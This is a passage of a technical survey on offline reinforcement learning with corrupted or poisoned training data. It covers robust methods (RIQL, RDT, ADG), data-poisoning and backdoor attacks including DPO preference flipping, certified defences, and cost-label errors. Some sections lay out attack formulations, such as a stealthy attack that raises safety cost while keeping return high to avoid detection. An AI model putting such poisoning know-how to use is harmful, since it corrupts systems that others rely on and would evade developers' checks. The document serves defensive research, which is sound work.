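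Li and colleagues suggest measuring how much a dataset helps by training on all three wrong rewards, then dividing the best achievable return by the difference between that return and the worst of the three results. If the best achievable score is 100, ATAC's ratio is 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 12, on the medium hopper data and 1.7 on the medium-expert half-cheetah data.

The same control would be useful for cost labels. Researchers could shuffle them among a dataset's trajectories and train on the result. If a method's true cost hardly changed, its stability under the DSRL filter would be little evidence of how it handles errors, because it would not have needed correct labels.

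Whether a dangerous event ends the episode also matters. In the highway data of Gelo and colleagues, a near-collision ended the episode, so a dangerous trajectory could still be recognisably short after its label was flipped to safe. A sufficiently pessimistic learner might avoid it anyway. If episodes continue after a violation, a learner cannot recognise dangerous trajectories by their shortness.

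### A safety experiment that needs correct costs

Li and colleagues also tested whether pessimism could replace a safety constraint. They removed every step with a nonzero cost from 16 of DSRL's SafetyGymnasium datasets, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the remaining steps with the true rewards. Neither algorithm had a cost threshold or a cost critic.

ATAC kept its average cost within the limit on nine of the 16 tasks and PSPI on six. Li and colleagues compared them with the best of DSRL's safe algorithms for each task, excluding behaviour cloning, and these met the limit on seven. So deleting dangerous steps worked about as well as methods built for constraints, except on the four Circle tasks, where ATAC and PSPI had costs between 2.4 and 6 times the limit.

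The filter in this experiment used the correct cost labels, so the experiment does not test the effect of wrong ones. That effect would depend on the kind of error. In the earlier example of a trajectory with 60 dangerous steps, scaling the costs down would leave all of them nonzero, so the filter would still remove every dangerous step. Setting 45 of the costs to zero would make the filter keep those 45 steps. The learner's pessimism would not guard against them, because they would be in its training data.

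The theory has the same limitation. Li and colleagues prove that the learned policy will probably visit only safe states if the data cover only safe states and some policy can stay within those states. This result holds even when the rewards are wrong, but it requires whoever selects the data to identify unsafe states correctly.

### How researchers corrupt individual elements

Li and colleagues replaced all the rewards. Most later experiments corrupt only a fraction of the steps, and they corrupt other parts of the record as well as rewards. Several later papers adapted the procedure from *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023). Each recorded step contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Yang and colleagues pick 30% of the steps at random (ε = 30%) and change one of these elements.

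| Element | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| State | Add noise of up to one standard deviation in each dimension | Search the same range for the state with the lowest estimated value |
| Action | Add noise in the same way | Search for the action with the lowest estimated value |
| Reward | Replace with a random number between −30 and 30 | Reverse the sign |
| Next state ("dynamics") | Add noise in the same way | Search for the next state with the lowest estimated value |

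For the searches, Yang and colleagues first train a separate agent on the clean data. They then adjust the state or action in 100 small steps of gradient descent to lower that agent's value estimate.

The adversarial version is still weaker than the worst case in the proofs, because it picks the steps to corrupt at random instead of concentrating on the rarest or most important ones. For rewards, it can even do less damage than the random version. EDAC, an offline algorithm with many critics, scored 57.3 on the walker task when 30% of the rewards had the wrong sign, but only 4.3 when the same share were random numbers between −30 and 30. Yang and colleagues chose that wide range because small random reward errors did little damage, as Li and colleagues had also found.

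### RIQL: limiting the influence of extreme values

Yang and colleagues found that IQL tolerated most kinds of corruption better than the other algorithms they tested. IQL trains its policy by weighted imitation, maximising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\!\big(\beta\,A(s,a)\big)\,\log\pi(a\mid s)\big],$$

where A(s, a) is the estimated advantage of the recorded action over the value of the state, and β controls how strongly the policy favours better actions. A wrong reward can give an action too much weight, but the policy still imitates only recorded actions. Ablation experiments suggested that this form of policy training contributed more to IQL's robustness than the way it learns values.

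IQL handled corrupted next states badly. A false next state can have a completely different value from the real one, which produces a few extreme targets for the critic. Squared error gives these targets a lot of influence. RIQL, or Robust IQL, therefore replaces it with the Huber loss,

$$\ell_\delta(x)=\begin{cases} x^2/(2\delta) & \text{if } |x|\le\delta,\\[2pt] |x|-\delta/2 & \text{if } |x|>\delta, \end{cases}$$

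where x is the prediction error. Beyond δ the loss grows in a straight line, so a target that is 100 units away pulls on the estimate no harder than one that is 10 units away.

RIQL also trains three or five critics instead of two, and uses a low quantile of their predictions. With five critics and a quantile of 0.25, this is the second-lowest prediction. The critics' predictions tend to differ more on corrupted steps, so those steps get lower values and less weight in the policy. Taking the minimum, as IQL does, could drive the values steadily downward when next states were corrupted. Finally, RIQL rescales each state dimension to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

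Yang and colleagues tested RIQL on medium-replay data for the hopper, walker and half-cheetah, where the survival instinct helps relatively little. Averaged over the four elements, RIQL scored 60.0 under random corruption, compared with 43.6 for IQL. Under adversarial corruption, RIQL scored 56.2 and IQL 33.1. The largest gain was on the hopper with adversarial errors in the next states, where RIQL scored 65.7 and IQL 1.3. In an ablation with all four elements corrupted, the Huber loss helped the most.

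Behaviour cloning lost only 0.4% of its clean score under random corruption, but its average score was just 23.7. It uses neither rewards nor next states, so errors in them cannot affect it. A method can therefore have a small percentage loss because it ignores the corrupted information. Absolute scores are more useful than percentage losses, and absolute costs would be more useful for judging safety.

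The published settings for RIQL also differ by task and by corrupted element. For random corruption, δ ranges from 0.1 for corrupted hopper states to 3 for corrupted walker rewards. Someone with real data might not know which element is corrupted or which δ works best for it.

Yang and colleagues prove that corruption adds an error of order √(ζ/N) to IQL, where ζ is the total corruption over N steps. Again, more data would not remove the error if a sensor failed at a constant rate. The corruption rate in these experiments was too high for the worst-case guarantees described earlier to be informative. RIQL could still score well because the errors fell on random steps.

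### Robust Decision Transformer: distrusting surprising labels

RIQL did much worse with less data. In *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept 10% of the trajectories for the three walking and running robots and 1% for the robot-hand tasks. They also used some kitchen-robot datasets that were already small. Because they stored whole trajectories, each next state was also the state one step later, which left only states, actions and rewards to corrupt.

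With 30% random corruption, RIQL averaged 29.3 on these datasets, slightly below behaviour cloning at 31.1. An unmodified decision transformer scored 45.1. Xu, Yang and colleagues modified it to build the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT). RDT scored 57.8 and had the best result in 24 of 27 tests. Under adversarial corruption, RDT scored 54.3 and the unmodified version scored 41.7.

RDT predicts rewards as well as actions, and makes three further changes to the decision transformer. During training it randomly removes some of the internal features that represent each input, so the model cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. It also multiplies the loss on each action and reward by a weight

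$$w=e^{-\beta e^2},$$

where e is the model's current prediction error and β here sets how quickly the weight falls. Surprising labels thus have less influence. The third change is to correct the dataset during training. The model keeps track of the mean and spread of its errors, and when an error is far outside the usual range, it permanently replaces the recorded action or reward with its own prediction. It then recalculates the returns for the rest of the trajectory.

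In the ablations, the weights helped the most, particularly with corrupted rewards. Both the weights and the corrections rely on wrong labels being harder to predict than right ones, which is reasonable for random noise because it has no pattern to learn. But a consistent fault, such as a camera that never detects motorcycles, produces labels that are easy to predict, so RDT would have no basis for down-weighting or correcting them.

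### ADG: repairing the dataset before training

Ambient Diffusion-Guided Dataset Recovery (*ADG*; Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates dataset repair from policy training. It uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data by predicting the noise added to it. These models ordinarily need clean examples, and if trained on partly corrupted data, they soon learn to reproduce the corruption.

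ADG avoids this by first adding a lot of noise to every sample. This gives the clean and corrupted samples similar distributions, and a first model learns to predict noise only at this level and above. Liu, Yang and colleagues apply the trained model to short windows of each trajectory and measure how much noise it predicts for the middle step. They rescale these measurements from 0 to 1 and flag every step above a threshold. In one of their tests, a threshold of 0.2 worked best, while 0.05 left too little data to learn from and 0.5 let too many corrupted steps through.

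A second diffusion model learns from the steps that passed and repairs the flagged ones. Any offline algorithm can train on the repaired dataset. The table shows average scores under random corruption, again with 30% of the data affected.

| Algorithm | States corrupted | After ADG | States, actions and rewards corrupted | After ADG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 10.6 | 15.4 | 0.9 | 10.2 |
| IQL | 24.9 | 37.4 | 19.0 | 34.0 |
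| RIQL | 24.7 | 40.2 | 22.9 | 37.0 |
| Decision transformer | 45.0 | 58.3 | 32.7 | 41.0 |
| RDT | 51.9 | 57.8 | 51.8 | 55.7 |

ADG raised every average. Plain IQL trained on repaired data also did better than RIQL trained on unrepaired data, so cleaning the data can help more than making the algorithm robust. This did not always hold for the sequence models. With all three elements corrupted, the decision transformer reached 41.0 on repaired data, well below the 51.8 that RDT reached on unrepaired data.

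Liu, Yang and colleagues found that performance did not recover even when they deleted exactly the corrupted steps. Performance fell most with small datasets, and the decision transformers could not function with gaps in their trajectories. This is a reason not to discard every suspicious record in offline safe learning, at least if the method is a sequence model such as CDT.

The main experiments corrupted either the states alone or the states, actions and rewards together, so they do not show whether ADG can find a false reward in an otherwise correct record. That case is closer to the problem of a false cost label, where the states and actions are usually accurate.

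### Newer work on corrupted data

Newer algorithms and benchmarks have largely superseded the scores above. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) improves RIQL by training it toward network weights that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. With randomly corrupted half-cheetah states, this raised RIQL's score from 26.0 to 33.7. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) starts from a RIQL policy and continues training online, which would let the learner check some of its wrong estimates against new experience.

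*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaces 20 to 40% of the actions with random ones during data collection. Its method had the best results at every noise level on a robot-arm task with a cube. In a maze task, the existing method ReBRAC did better at lower noise levels, but Drift Q-Learning was ahead at 40%. The data accurately record the bad behaviour that random actions produce and contain no false entries, so this experiment tests something slightly different from the earlier ones.

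*Conservative Offline Robot Policy Learning via Posterior-Transition Reweighting* (2026) studies large robot models. Its method gives less weight to recordings whose consequences are hard to match to the actions that supposedly caused them. Combining several kinds of corruption lowered the success rate of ordinary fine-tuning by 12.9 percentage points on one benchmark and 17.8 on another. With reweighting, the drops were 6.8 and 9.8 points.

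None of these 2026 papers appears to repeat the comparison of RIQL, RDT and ADG under the original conditions, so there is no simple up-to-date ranking. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 algorithms under 273 sets of disturbances, but these disturbances affect policies during deployment, not the training data. The library's list of robust methods does not include RIQL, RDT or ADG, and its robust methods for safety constraints all learn online.

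### Rare accidents can look like errors

A search found no tests of RIQL, RDT or ADG on tasks with a cost constraint, so it is unclear how well they would handle cost labels. A small example shows why applying these methods to costs unchanged could be dangerous.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 records of the same action in the same state. The cost is 0 in 99 of them and 1 in the other, which records an accident. The mean cost is 0.01 and the median is 0. Over an episode of 1,000 such steps, the predicted cost return is 10 using the mean and 0 using the median. If the cost threshold κ is 5, a learner using the median would accept behaviour that a learner using the mean would reject.

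The Huber loss gives an answer between the two. For δ below 0.99, the estimate q that minimises the total loss satisfies

$$99\,\frac{q}{\delta}=1,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{\delta}{99}.$$

With δ = 0.1, the estimated cost is about 0.001 per step, or 1 per episode, and the behaviour passes. With δ at 1 or more, the loss is quadratic over the whole range and the estimate is the correct 0.01. Whether δ is large enough depends on the cost of the accident. If the accident had a cost of 100 and δ were 1, the estimate would again be about 0.01, although the true average would be 1.

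More data would not correct these estimates if accidents kept occurring at the same rate. Yang and colleagues prove that Huber regression can recover the true average as a dataset grows, but only with a suitable δ and noise that averages to zero. The noise from a sensor that misses costs does not average to zero, because its errors all have the same sign.

A robust estimate can be more accurate than the mean. In the invented dataset's shared-state case, the false labels lower the mean cost of the dangerous behaviour to 55.5, but the median stays at the correct value, 60. The table compares this case with three ways that 99 zeros and a single 1 can arise.

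| What happened | Recorded costs | True average | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One real accident | 99 × 0, 1 × 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| No accident, one false alarm | 99 × 0, 1 × 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Ten real accidents, nine missed | 99 × 0, 1 × 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Dangerous behaviour, some costs reduced | 540 × 60, 60 × 15 | 60 | 55.5 | 60 |

Robust estimates therefore suit behaviour that nearly always incurs a safety cost, where a few low labels are probably wrong. They are a poor choice for behaviour that is usually harmless but occasionally disastrous. For example, if one in ten attempts to overtake on a blind bend meets an oncoming car, the median cost is still zero.

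The problem is smaller when the recorded state explains the accident. If the record shows a pedestrian in front of the car, a flexible network can learn to predict a high cost whenever a pedestrian is there, so the accident is no longer an outlier among otherwise identical steps. But this requires enough similar examples, and serious accidents are usually rare in the data.

RDT's correction step could do more lasting damage. The published method corrects only actions and rewards. If someone extended it to costs and the model predicted 0.01 for each of the 100 steps, the accident's error would be 0.99 and all the others 0.01, which puts the accident almost ten standard deviations above the mean error. With a cutoff of five standard deviations, the method would replace the true cost of 1 with 0.01 and erase the only record of the accident. In general, the error for one accident in n otherwise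 identical steps is √(n − 1) standard deviations above the mean, so rarer accidents look more like errors, and any rarer than about one in 26 steps would exceed the cutoff.

ADG might have the same difficulty if its detector classified a sudden cost as noise. But it might also help to restore missing costs. If the states showed two cars touching and the cost was zero, a model trained on enough correctly labelled collisions could detect the mismatch and correct the cost. Nobody appears to have tested this.

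Other parts of these methods would need little or no change. RIQL uses a low quantile of its critics' predictions because underestimating reward is cautious. For cost, the cautious choice is a high quantile, which would raise the estimate wherever the critics disagreed. Rescaling the states does not depend on the labels, so it should work unchanged.

Some methods try to keep the rare large costs while tolerating label errors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) presents a method that learns a distribution of costs from human preferences, and measures its distance from the true distribution. In a robot navigation task, the distance was 16.8 with correct labels, 36.8 with 10% wrong and 82.8 with 30% wrong. With 30% wrong, a simpler method did slightly better, at 79.6. In a driving task, the distance grew only from 5.9 to 9.4, which the paper attributes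 to clearer safety boundaries such as lane lines. Preserving rare costs seems feasible at low error rates, but not reliably at high ones.

A direct test would train two versions of a cost critic on DSRL data, one with squared error and one with the Huber loss, and compare their true costs in the simulator. Researchers should include tasks where violations are common and tasks where they are rare, because the example suggests opposite results for the two. They would also need to vary the direction of the errors, because testing only false alarms would favour the Huber loss and hide its weakness when real accidents are erased.

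The first three rows of the last table have identical records, so no loss function can distinguish them. We need evidence from outside the labels to determine whether the single cost of 1 was a real accident and whether any of the zeros should also have been 1. In *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, Pandian and Baheri (2025) get this evidence by training a classifier to compare each trajectory with a small set of verified clean ones, then use its output to set the trajectory's weight. For this to protect against rare accidents, the verified set would have to include some, or the classifier could misclassify a correctly recorded accident as corruption.

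## Experiments with deliberate poisoning

The adversarial tests of RIQL, RDT and ADG still corrupted randomly chosen steps. Someone who wanted to sabotage a policy would also choose which steps to corrupt. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a person could get access to the data. Anyone can publish recordings, and developers train on these shared data to avoid the cost of collecting their own. A malicious contributor, or a firm that processes the data, could alter a small part of the dataset before training starts, an attack known as data poisoning.

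Some attackers want to make the learner's return as low as possible, and others want the learner to adopt a particular policy. In a backdoor attack, the attacker wants a policy that behaves normally until it encounters a trigger, such as a certain state of the environment.

Many studies assume that attackers know the learning algorithm, but *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced the first black-box attack on rewards in offline datasets, which works without that knowledge. Attackers may be able to change only the rewards, or they may also be able to change states, actions and whole trajectories.

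Finally, a budget caps the share of records changed, the size of each change or the total change. For example, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), which concerns online learning, adds up the absolute changes to all rewards. Researchers usually keep the budget small, reasoning that large changes would attract attention. However, someone who contributes 1% of a pooled dataset could put anything in it, so unlimited changes to a small share of records may be at least as realistic as small changes everywhere.

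### One optimisation inside another

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, wrote the attacker's task as an optimisation problem. Let D be the clean dataset, D̃ the altered one, π̂(D̃) the policy that the learner gets from it, and π† the policy that the attacker wants. The attacker solves

$$\min_{\tilde D}\ \lVert \tilde D-D\rVert\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat\pi(\tilde D)=\pi^{\dagger}.$$

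The attacker's problem has two levels because training is itself an optimisation. To judge any change to the data, the attacker has to work out which policy it would produce. An attacker with a fixed budget looks for the change within that budget that does the most harm.

With neural networks, checking the exact effect of a single change to the data would mean training a new policy, so practical attacks rely on approximations. Ma and colleagues studied simpler learners, including one that keeps a table of the average recorded reward for each state and action, then calculates the best policy. For this learner, they could find exactly the smallest change to the rewards that makes the attack succeed, with the rest of the data left unchanged.

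Their first example has two states, and in each the learner can stay or move to the other. Staying earns 1 and moving earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, staying forever is worth 10, while moving once and then staying is worth 9. Suppose the attacker wants the learner always to move, and wants moving to look better than staying by at least 1. If the size of an attack is the square root of the sum of squared changes to the rewards, the smallest successful attack swaps the rewards, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1, and leaves the recorded states and actions unchanged.

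Ma and colleagues prove that changing the rewards can make this learner adopt any policy if the data contain every action in every state. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020) extends the result to learners that maximise the average reward per step. The attack requires larger changes when the target policy looks worse on the clean data.

Real datasets rarely contain every action in every state. Reversed-reward experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that, because of this, poisoning the rewards alone may have little effect on a pessimistic learner whose dataset shows mostly good behaviour.

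### Disguising rare action sequences

Zhou and colleagues altered the recorded states and actions but not the rewards. Their attack finds short sequences of behaviour that are rare in the dataset and changes them slightly so that they resemble common ones. This leaves the learner with even fewer examples of the situations for which it already had the fewest.

Their theoretical argument uses the ratio of how often the learned policy takes an action to how often that action appears in the dataset. If this ratio can reach C for a single step, it can reach Cˡ for a sequence of l steps, so C = 2 gives 32 over five steps. The bound on the learner's error grows by the same factor, although the actual error may be much smaller.

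The experiments used a million recorded steps for each of three simulated robots and 100,000 for a driving task in the Carla simulator. The attack was tested on four algorithms, CQL, BEAR, BCQ and behaviour cloning. It altered 1% of the data and changed each number by less than 5% of the largest value in the same state or action. The table gives the average loss of return over the four algorithms. For the last column, the attacker first trained an agent on the data and used its internal features to decide which behaviours were similar.

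| Task | Average clean return | Loss using raw data | Loss using learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 2,203 | 87% | 92% |
| Hopper | 2,613 | 89% | 93% |
| Half-cheetah | 4,456 | 86% | 88% |
| Carla driving | 283 | 68% | 85% |

An attacker who could see only 1% of the walker data reduced CQL's return by 70%, compared with 86% for one who could see all of it. Disguising the rare sequences did more harm than deleting them, so the false records themselves caused part of the damage.

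It is hard to explain why behaviour cloning lost 86% to 89% of its return on the robot tasks, when 99% of the actions it imitated were unchanged and the rest were nearly right. In the RIQL experiments, random corruption of far more steps barely affected behaviour cloning. Perhaps the robot learns to recover its balance from the rare sequences, and falls without them. But Zhou and colleagues used a single random seed for each simulator, so it would be worth repeating the experiment with more seeds before relying on the exact size of the effect.

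They also tested whether a detector called GradCon could detect an attack that altered 5% of the data. GradCon flags records that would change a trained network in unusual ways. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies it finds, exceeds 87% on other kinds of data. On the poisoned data it averaged 12.5%, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attack is almost undetectable. However, GradCon scored 12.0% on the clean data, so it may be unsuited to these recordings, and a detector designed for trajectories might do better.

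This attack could especially matter for safety because emergency braking and swerving are rare in most driving logs. An attacker who disguised those sequences might leave ordinary driving almost unchanged. The experiments measured only return, so they don't show whether this would happen.

### Spending one budget unevenly

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from the idea that some records influence a critic much more than others. They estimate a record's influence from the gap between the critic's prediction and its training target. Their attack divides one perturbation budget across the whole dataset, making larger changes to records with larger gaps.

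They compared it with three simpler forms of corruption. The first adds random noise to random records. The second changes random records in a deliberately harmful direction. The third makes harmful changes of equal size to the records with the largest gaps. The table shows the loss of return on the walker task at the most damaging setting, averaged over five seeds.

| Victim | Random noise | Harmful changes, random records | Harmful changes, selected records | Uneven budget |
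|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 15% | 43% | 75% | 82% |
| BCQ | 8% | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| BEAR | 9% | 45% | 80% | 85% |
| IQL | 2% | 11% | 27% | 33% |

Most of the damage comes from choosing harmful changes and influential records. Spreading the budget unevenly adds only four to seven percentage points. In one of CQL's seven settings, the equal-sized attack did slightly more harm than the uneven one, although Qiu and colleagues write that the uneven attack did better in every configuration.

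Each setting pairs two numbers, from 0.01 with 0.5 to 0.1 with 0.05, and their product stays at about 0.005. A larger share of altered records appears to be paired with a smaller change to each record. At the mildest setting, the uneven attack reduced CQL's return by 28% and IQL's by 14%. IQL was the least affected algorithm here, though it also had the lowest clean return. In the RIQL study, it also tolerated most random corruption better than other algorithms.

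Qiu and colleagues describe experiments on three robots but report scores only for the walker. They also claim that the attack evades statistical and spectral detectors, without reporting a test of any detector.

### Flipping human preferences

Attackers can also target human judgements. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on pairs of responses by making the preferred one more likely. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) analyse an attacker who flips some of the preferences, for a simple class of policies. They prove that each flip shifts the gradient of the training loss by a fixed amount, whatever the policy's current parameters. The attacker therefore needs a set of flips whose shifts add up to the right total, which takes at least

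$$\frac{\lVert g^{\dagger}\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. Here g† is the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy, and β is a DPO setting that controls how strongly each comparison counts. If g† has length 20 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 100 flips. This gradient is a sum over all comparisons, so it usually grows with the dataset, and so does the number of flips. Some targets may be out of reach, because a flipped preference can take only one other value, whereas Ma and colleagues let the attacker set rewards to any number. Work on defences has also begun, as in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). The safe-or-unsafe judgements that some offline methods use as cost labels could be flipped too, but the analysis by Yang, Xu and Lai covers preferences only.

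### Targeted attacks and random noise

A successful attack proves that a method can fail badly with a given amount of corruption. A test with the same amount of random noise can miss this. In the experiment above, CQL lost 15% under random noise and 82% under a different arrangement of the same amount of corruption. An engineer who tested it only with random noise might have called it fairly robust.

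Random noise is the better test for estimating the harm from faults that affect records independently, such as occasional logging errors. An attack would greatly exaggerate that harm, because the arrangement that Qiu and colleagues calculated would almost never arise by chance. Neither test covers a systematic fault, such as the camera that misses motorcycles, so researchers would have to simulate that separately.

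An attack that fails proves much less than one that succeeds, because a better attack may exist. Attacks can show that the worst case is at least as bad as the damage observed, but showing that it is no worse than some limit requires a proof.

### Voting among separately trained policies

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first practical way to calculate such limits for offline reinforcement learning. The developer divides the trajectories into, say, 50 groups and trains a separate policy on each. At every step, the policies vote on which action to take. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to a group using only that trajectory's contents, so an attacker who alters one trajectory cannot change which groups the others are in.

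Suppose 40 policies vote to brake and 10 vote to continue. Adding or removing one trajectory affects one group, so it changes at most one vote. Even if an attacker switches 14 votes, braking still wins by 26 to 24. In general, an attack that affects K groups cannot change the action if the lead is greater than 2K. Likewise, if the lead on suspect data is greater than 2K and the attack affected at most K groups, clean data would have led to the same action.

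Replacing a trajectory can affect two groups, because the old version leaves one and the new version may enter another. In this example, the vote can therefore withstand seven replacements. The formula in the experiments used only the states, so a trajectory with false reward or cost labels would stay in its group, and the vote could withstand 14 such trajectories.

Wu and colleagues tested COPA on two Atari games and a highway driving simulator, using several learning algorithms. This table gives the results of simple voting with DQN, a standard algorithm for discrete actions. The tolerated sizes are averages over all steps, and a replacement counts as two changes.

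| Task | Tolerated changes, 30 groups | Tolerated changes, 50 groups | Return, ordinary training | Return, 50 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 9.9 | 16.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Breakout | 1.1 | 2.1 | 97.6 | 60.3 |
| Highway | 4.4 | 7.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |

In Freeway, where the player crosses a road, moving forward is nearly always right and the policies mostly agree. In Breakout, the correct action changes quickly as the ball approaches the paddle. The average tolerance can hide close votes at moments when a mistake would be disastrous. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried combining votes over several recent steps. This raised the average tolerance slightly in Freeway, but in the highway simulator, combining four steps reduced the return from 29.1 to 13.4.

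With 50 groups, no vote can withstand more than about 25 changes, however large the dataset is. For Freeway's 121,892 trajectories, that is 0.02%. Using more groups would raise the limit but leave each policy with less data. Dividing the data could be a serious problem for safety, because if a dataset contains ten recorded accidents, at most ten of the 50 policies learn from an accident, and the other 40 or more can outvote them.

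Wu and colleagues can also calculate a minimum return by searching through every sequence of actions that the attacker could cause. The search assumes an environment without randomness and becomes slow for long episodes, so they limited it to 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout.

### Certificates from noisy training

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a technique from privacy research. They limit how much each record or trajectory can influence an update during training, and then add random noise to the update. Changing r records can then alter the probability of any result only by a limited amount. If returns lie between 0 and b, the expected return J satisfies

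$$J(\text{poisoned})\ \ge\ e^{-\rho}\,\big(J(\text{clean})-b\,\delta\big),$$

where ρ and δ depend on r and the amount of noise. With ρ = 0.7 and a very small δ, the attacker can reduce the expected return by at most about half. Unlike COPA, this method works with continuous actions and random environments.

On the half-cheetah task, Liu, Cullen and colleagues also tested their defence by replacing the rewards in some of the 2,000 trajectories with random numbers between −1 and 1, or by reversing the rewards' signs. Without poisoning, the defended policy's return was 87.0, compared with 96.5 for ordinary training without noise.

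| Trajectories poisoned | Random rewards | Reversed rewards | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| 20% | 75.9 | 61.0 | 23.2 |

Reversing the rewards did more harm than randomising them, unlike in one of the RIQL experiments, where the random rewards ranged from −30 to 30. With 20% of the trajectories poisoned, the return under the worst possible attack could be anywhere from the guaranteed minimum of 23.2 to 61.0. The reversal attack was simple, and a better one might have brought the return closer to that minimum.

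The paper's main comparison with COPA is misleading because it uses percentages of datasets that differ greatly in size. For Freeway, Liu, Cullen and colleagues guarantee that the return falls by less than half with up to 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, and give COPA's figure as 0.008%. But they had only 976 trajectories, while Wu and colleagues had 121,892 for COPA, so the percentages correspond to about 70 and 10 trajectories. In Breakout, they correspond to about 75 and 16. The newer method still does better, but by a factor of five to seven rather than the several hundred implied by the percentages. It also reduces performance in Breakout, where DQN's return fell from 385 to 321 at the moderate noise level and to 268 at the highest.

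### Attacks that raise cost and keep return

The attacks and certificates above all concern return or the stability of actions. Research on attacks against safety mostly assumes a different kind of access. *PNAct* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a safe reinforcement learning agent take dangerous actions in certain states and behave normally otherwise. The attacker changes the training loss, so controlling part of a dataset would not be enough. The attacks on observations described earlier can also raise cost, but they happen after deployment. A brief search found no attack or certificate aimed at stored cost labels, but it was too limited to show that none exists.

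Such an attacker might solve the problem

$$\max_{\tilde D}\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi(\tilde D)}[C]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi(\tilde D)}[R]\ge R_0,\quad \lVert\tilde D-D\rVert\le B,$$

where C is the true cost return, R₀ is a return high enough to avoid suspicion and B is the budget. When an attack destroys 80% of the return, the robot falls over or the car stops making progress, and almost any test before deployment would reveal it. A policy that satisfies the first constraint would pass a test of performance. If the cost measurements came from the same corrupted source as the labels, it would also appear to be safe.

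The attack could even look like an improvement, just as the false labels in the invented dataset made a dangerous CDT policy look better than the cautious one. Trusted cost measurements would quickly expose such a policy but could still miss rarer dangers. If an attack caused one serious crash per 1,000 episodes, a test of 50 episodes, the number Zhou and colleagues used, would show no crash about 95% of the time. An engineer would need around 3,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

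An attacker might find it difficult to keep the return high. CPQ, for example, lost reward as well as safety under the DSRL filter. The attack would probably be easier on tasks where risky behaviour earns more reward, because the attacker would then only have to hide the cost.

The noisy-training method might provide a certificate against such attacks. The result that gives a minimum for return also gives a maximum, and it applies to any bounded quantity. For true cost, it would read

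$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{poisoned}}]\ \le\ e^{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{clean}}]+C_{\max}\,\delta .$$

With a clean cost of 10, ρ = 0.5, C_max = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, the limit is 17.5, which is below the threshold of 20. With ρ = 0.7, it is 21.1, so the guarantee fails. Liu, Cullen and colleagues apply the result only to return. Applied to cost, it could help a developer who has trained a policy on trusted data, measured its true cost, and now wants to retrain with r more trajectories from a new contributor.

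## Experiments with annotator errors

Wrong cost labels can also come from unintentional errors by people and monitoring systems. These errors matter most when a dataset has no per-step costs, because the annotator's judgment is then the only information about danger.

Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, explain why step costs are often missing. A cost function for driving would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and every nearby road user, and people differ in what they consider safe. Scoring every step by hand would be expensive, and people are less consistent with numerical scores than with yes-or-no answers. Researchers therefore ask for coarser judgments, such as when a supervisor stopped an episode, a safe or unsafe label, or a small set of trajectories that the policy should not imitate. The training method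 must infer from these judgments which steps were dangerous.

### Copying a mark to every step

In the method that Chirra and colleagues propose, an evaluator watches a trajectory and then marks each segment of it unsafe if anything unsafe happened there. The method copies the mark to every step in the segment and trains a classifier on the steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate of the probability that a step is safe is

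$$p_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)+n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)},$$

where the two counts are how often that state and action occur in segments marked safe and unsafe. The step gets a cost of 1 if the estimate is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

If the evaluator makes no mistakes, an unsafe step occurs only in segments marked unsafe, so it always gets a cost of 1. A harmless step may also get a cost of 1 if it usually occurs close to unsafe ones. All the errors in the inferred costs are therefore false alarms, and Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy within the limit on inferred cost is also within the limit on true cost.

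The proof no longer holds if the evaluator misses some hazards. Suppose an evaluator overlooks a hazard in 30% of the segments that contain it. The estimate for the hazardous step rises from 0 to 0.3, which is still below one half, so the step keeps its cost of 1. If the evaluator overlooks the hazard 60% of the time, the estimate rises to 0.6 and the step is wrongly labeled with a cost of 0.

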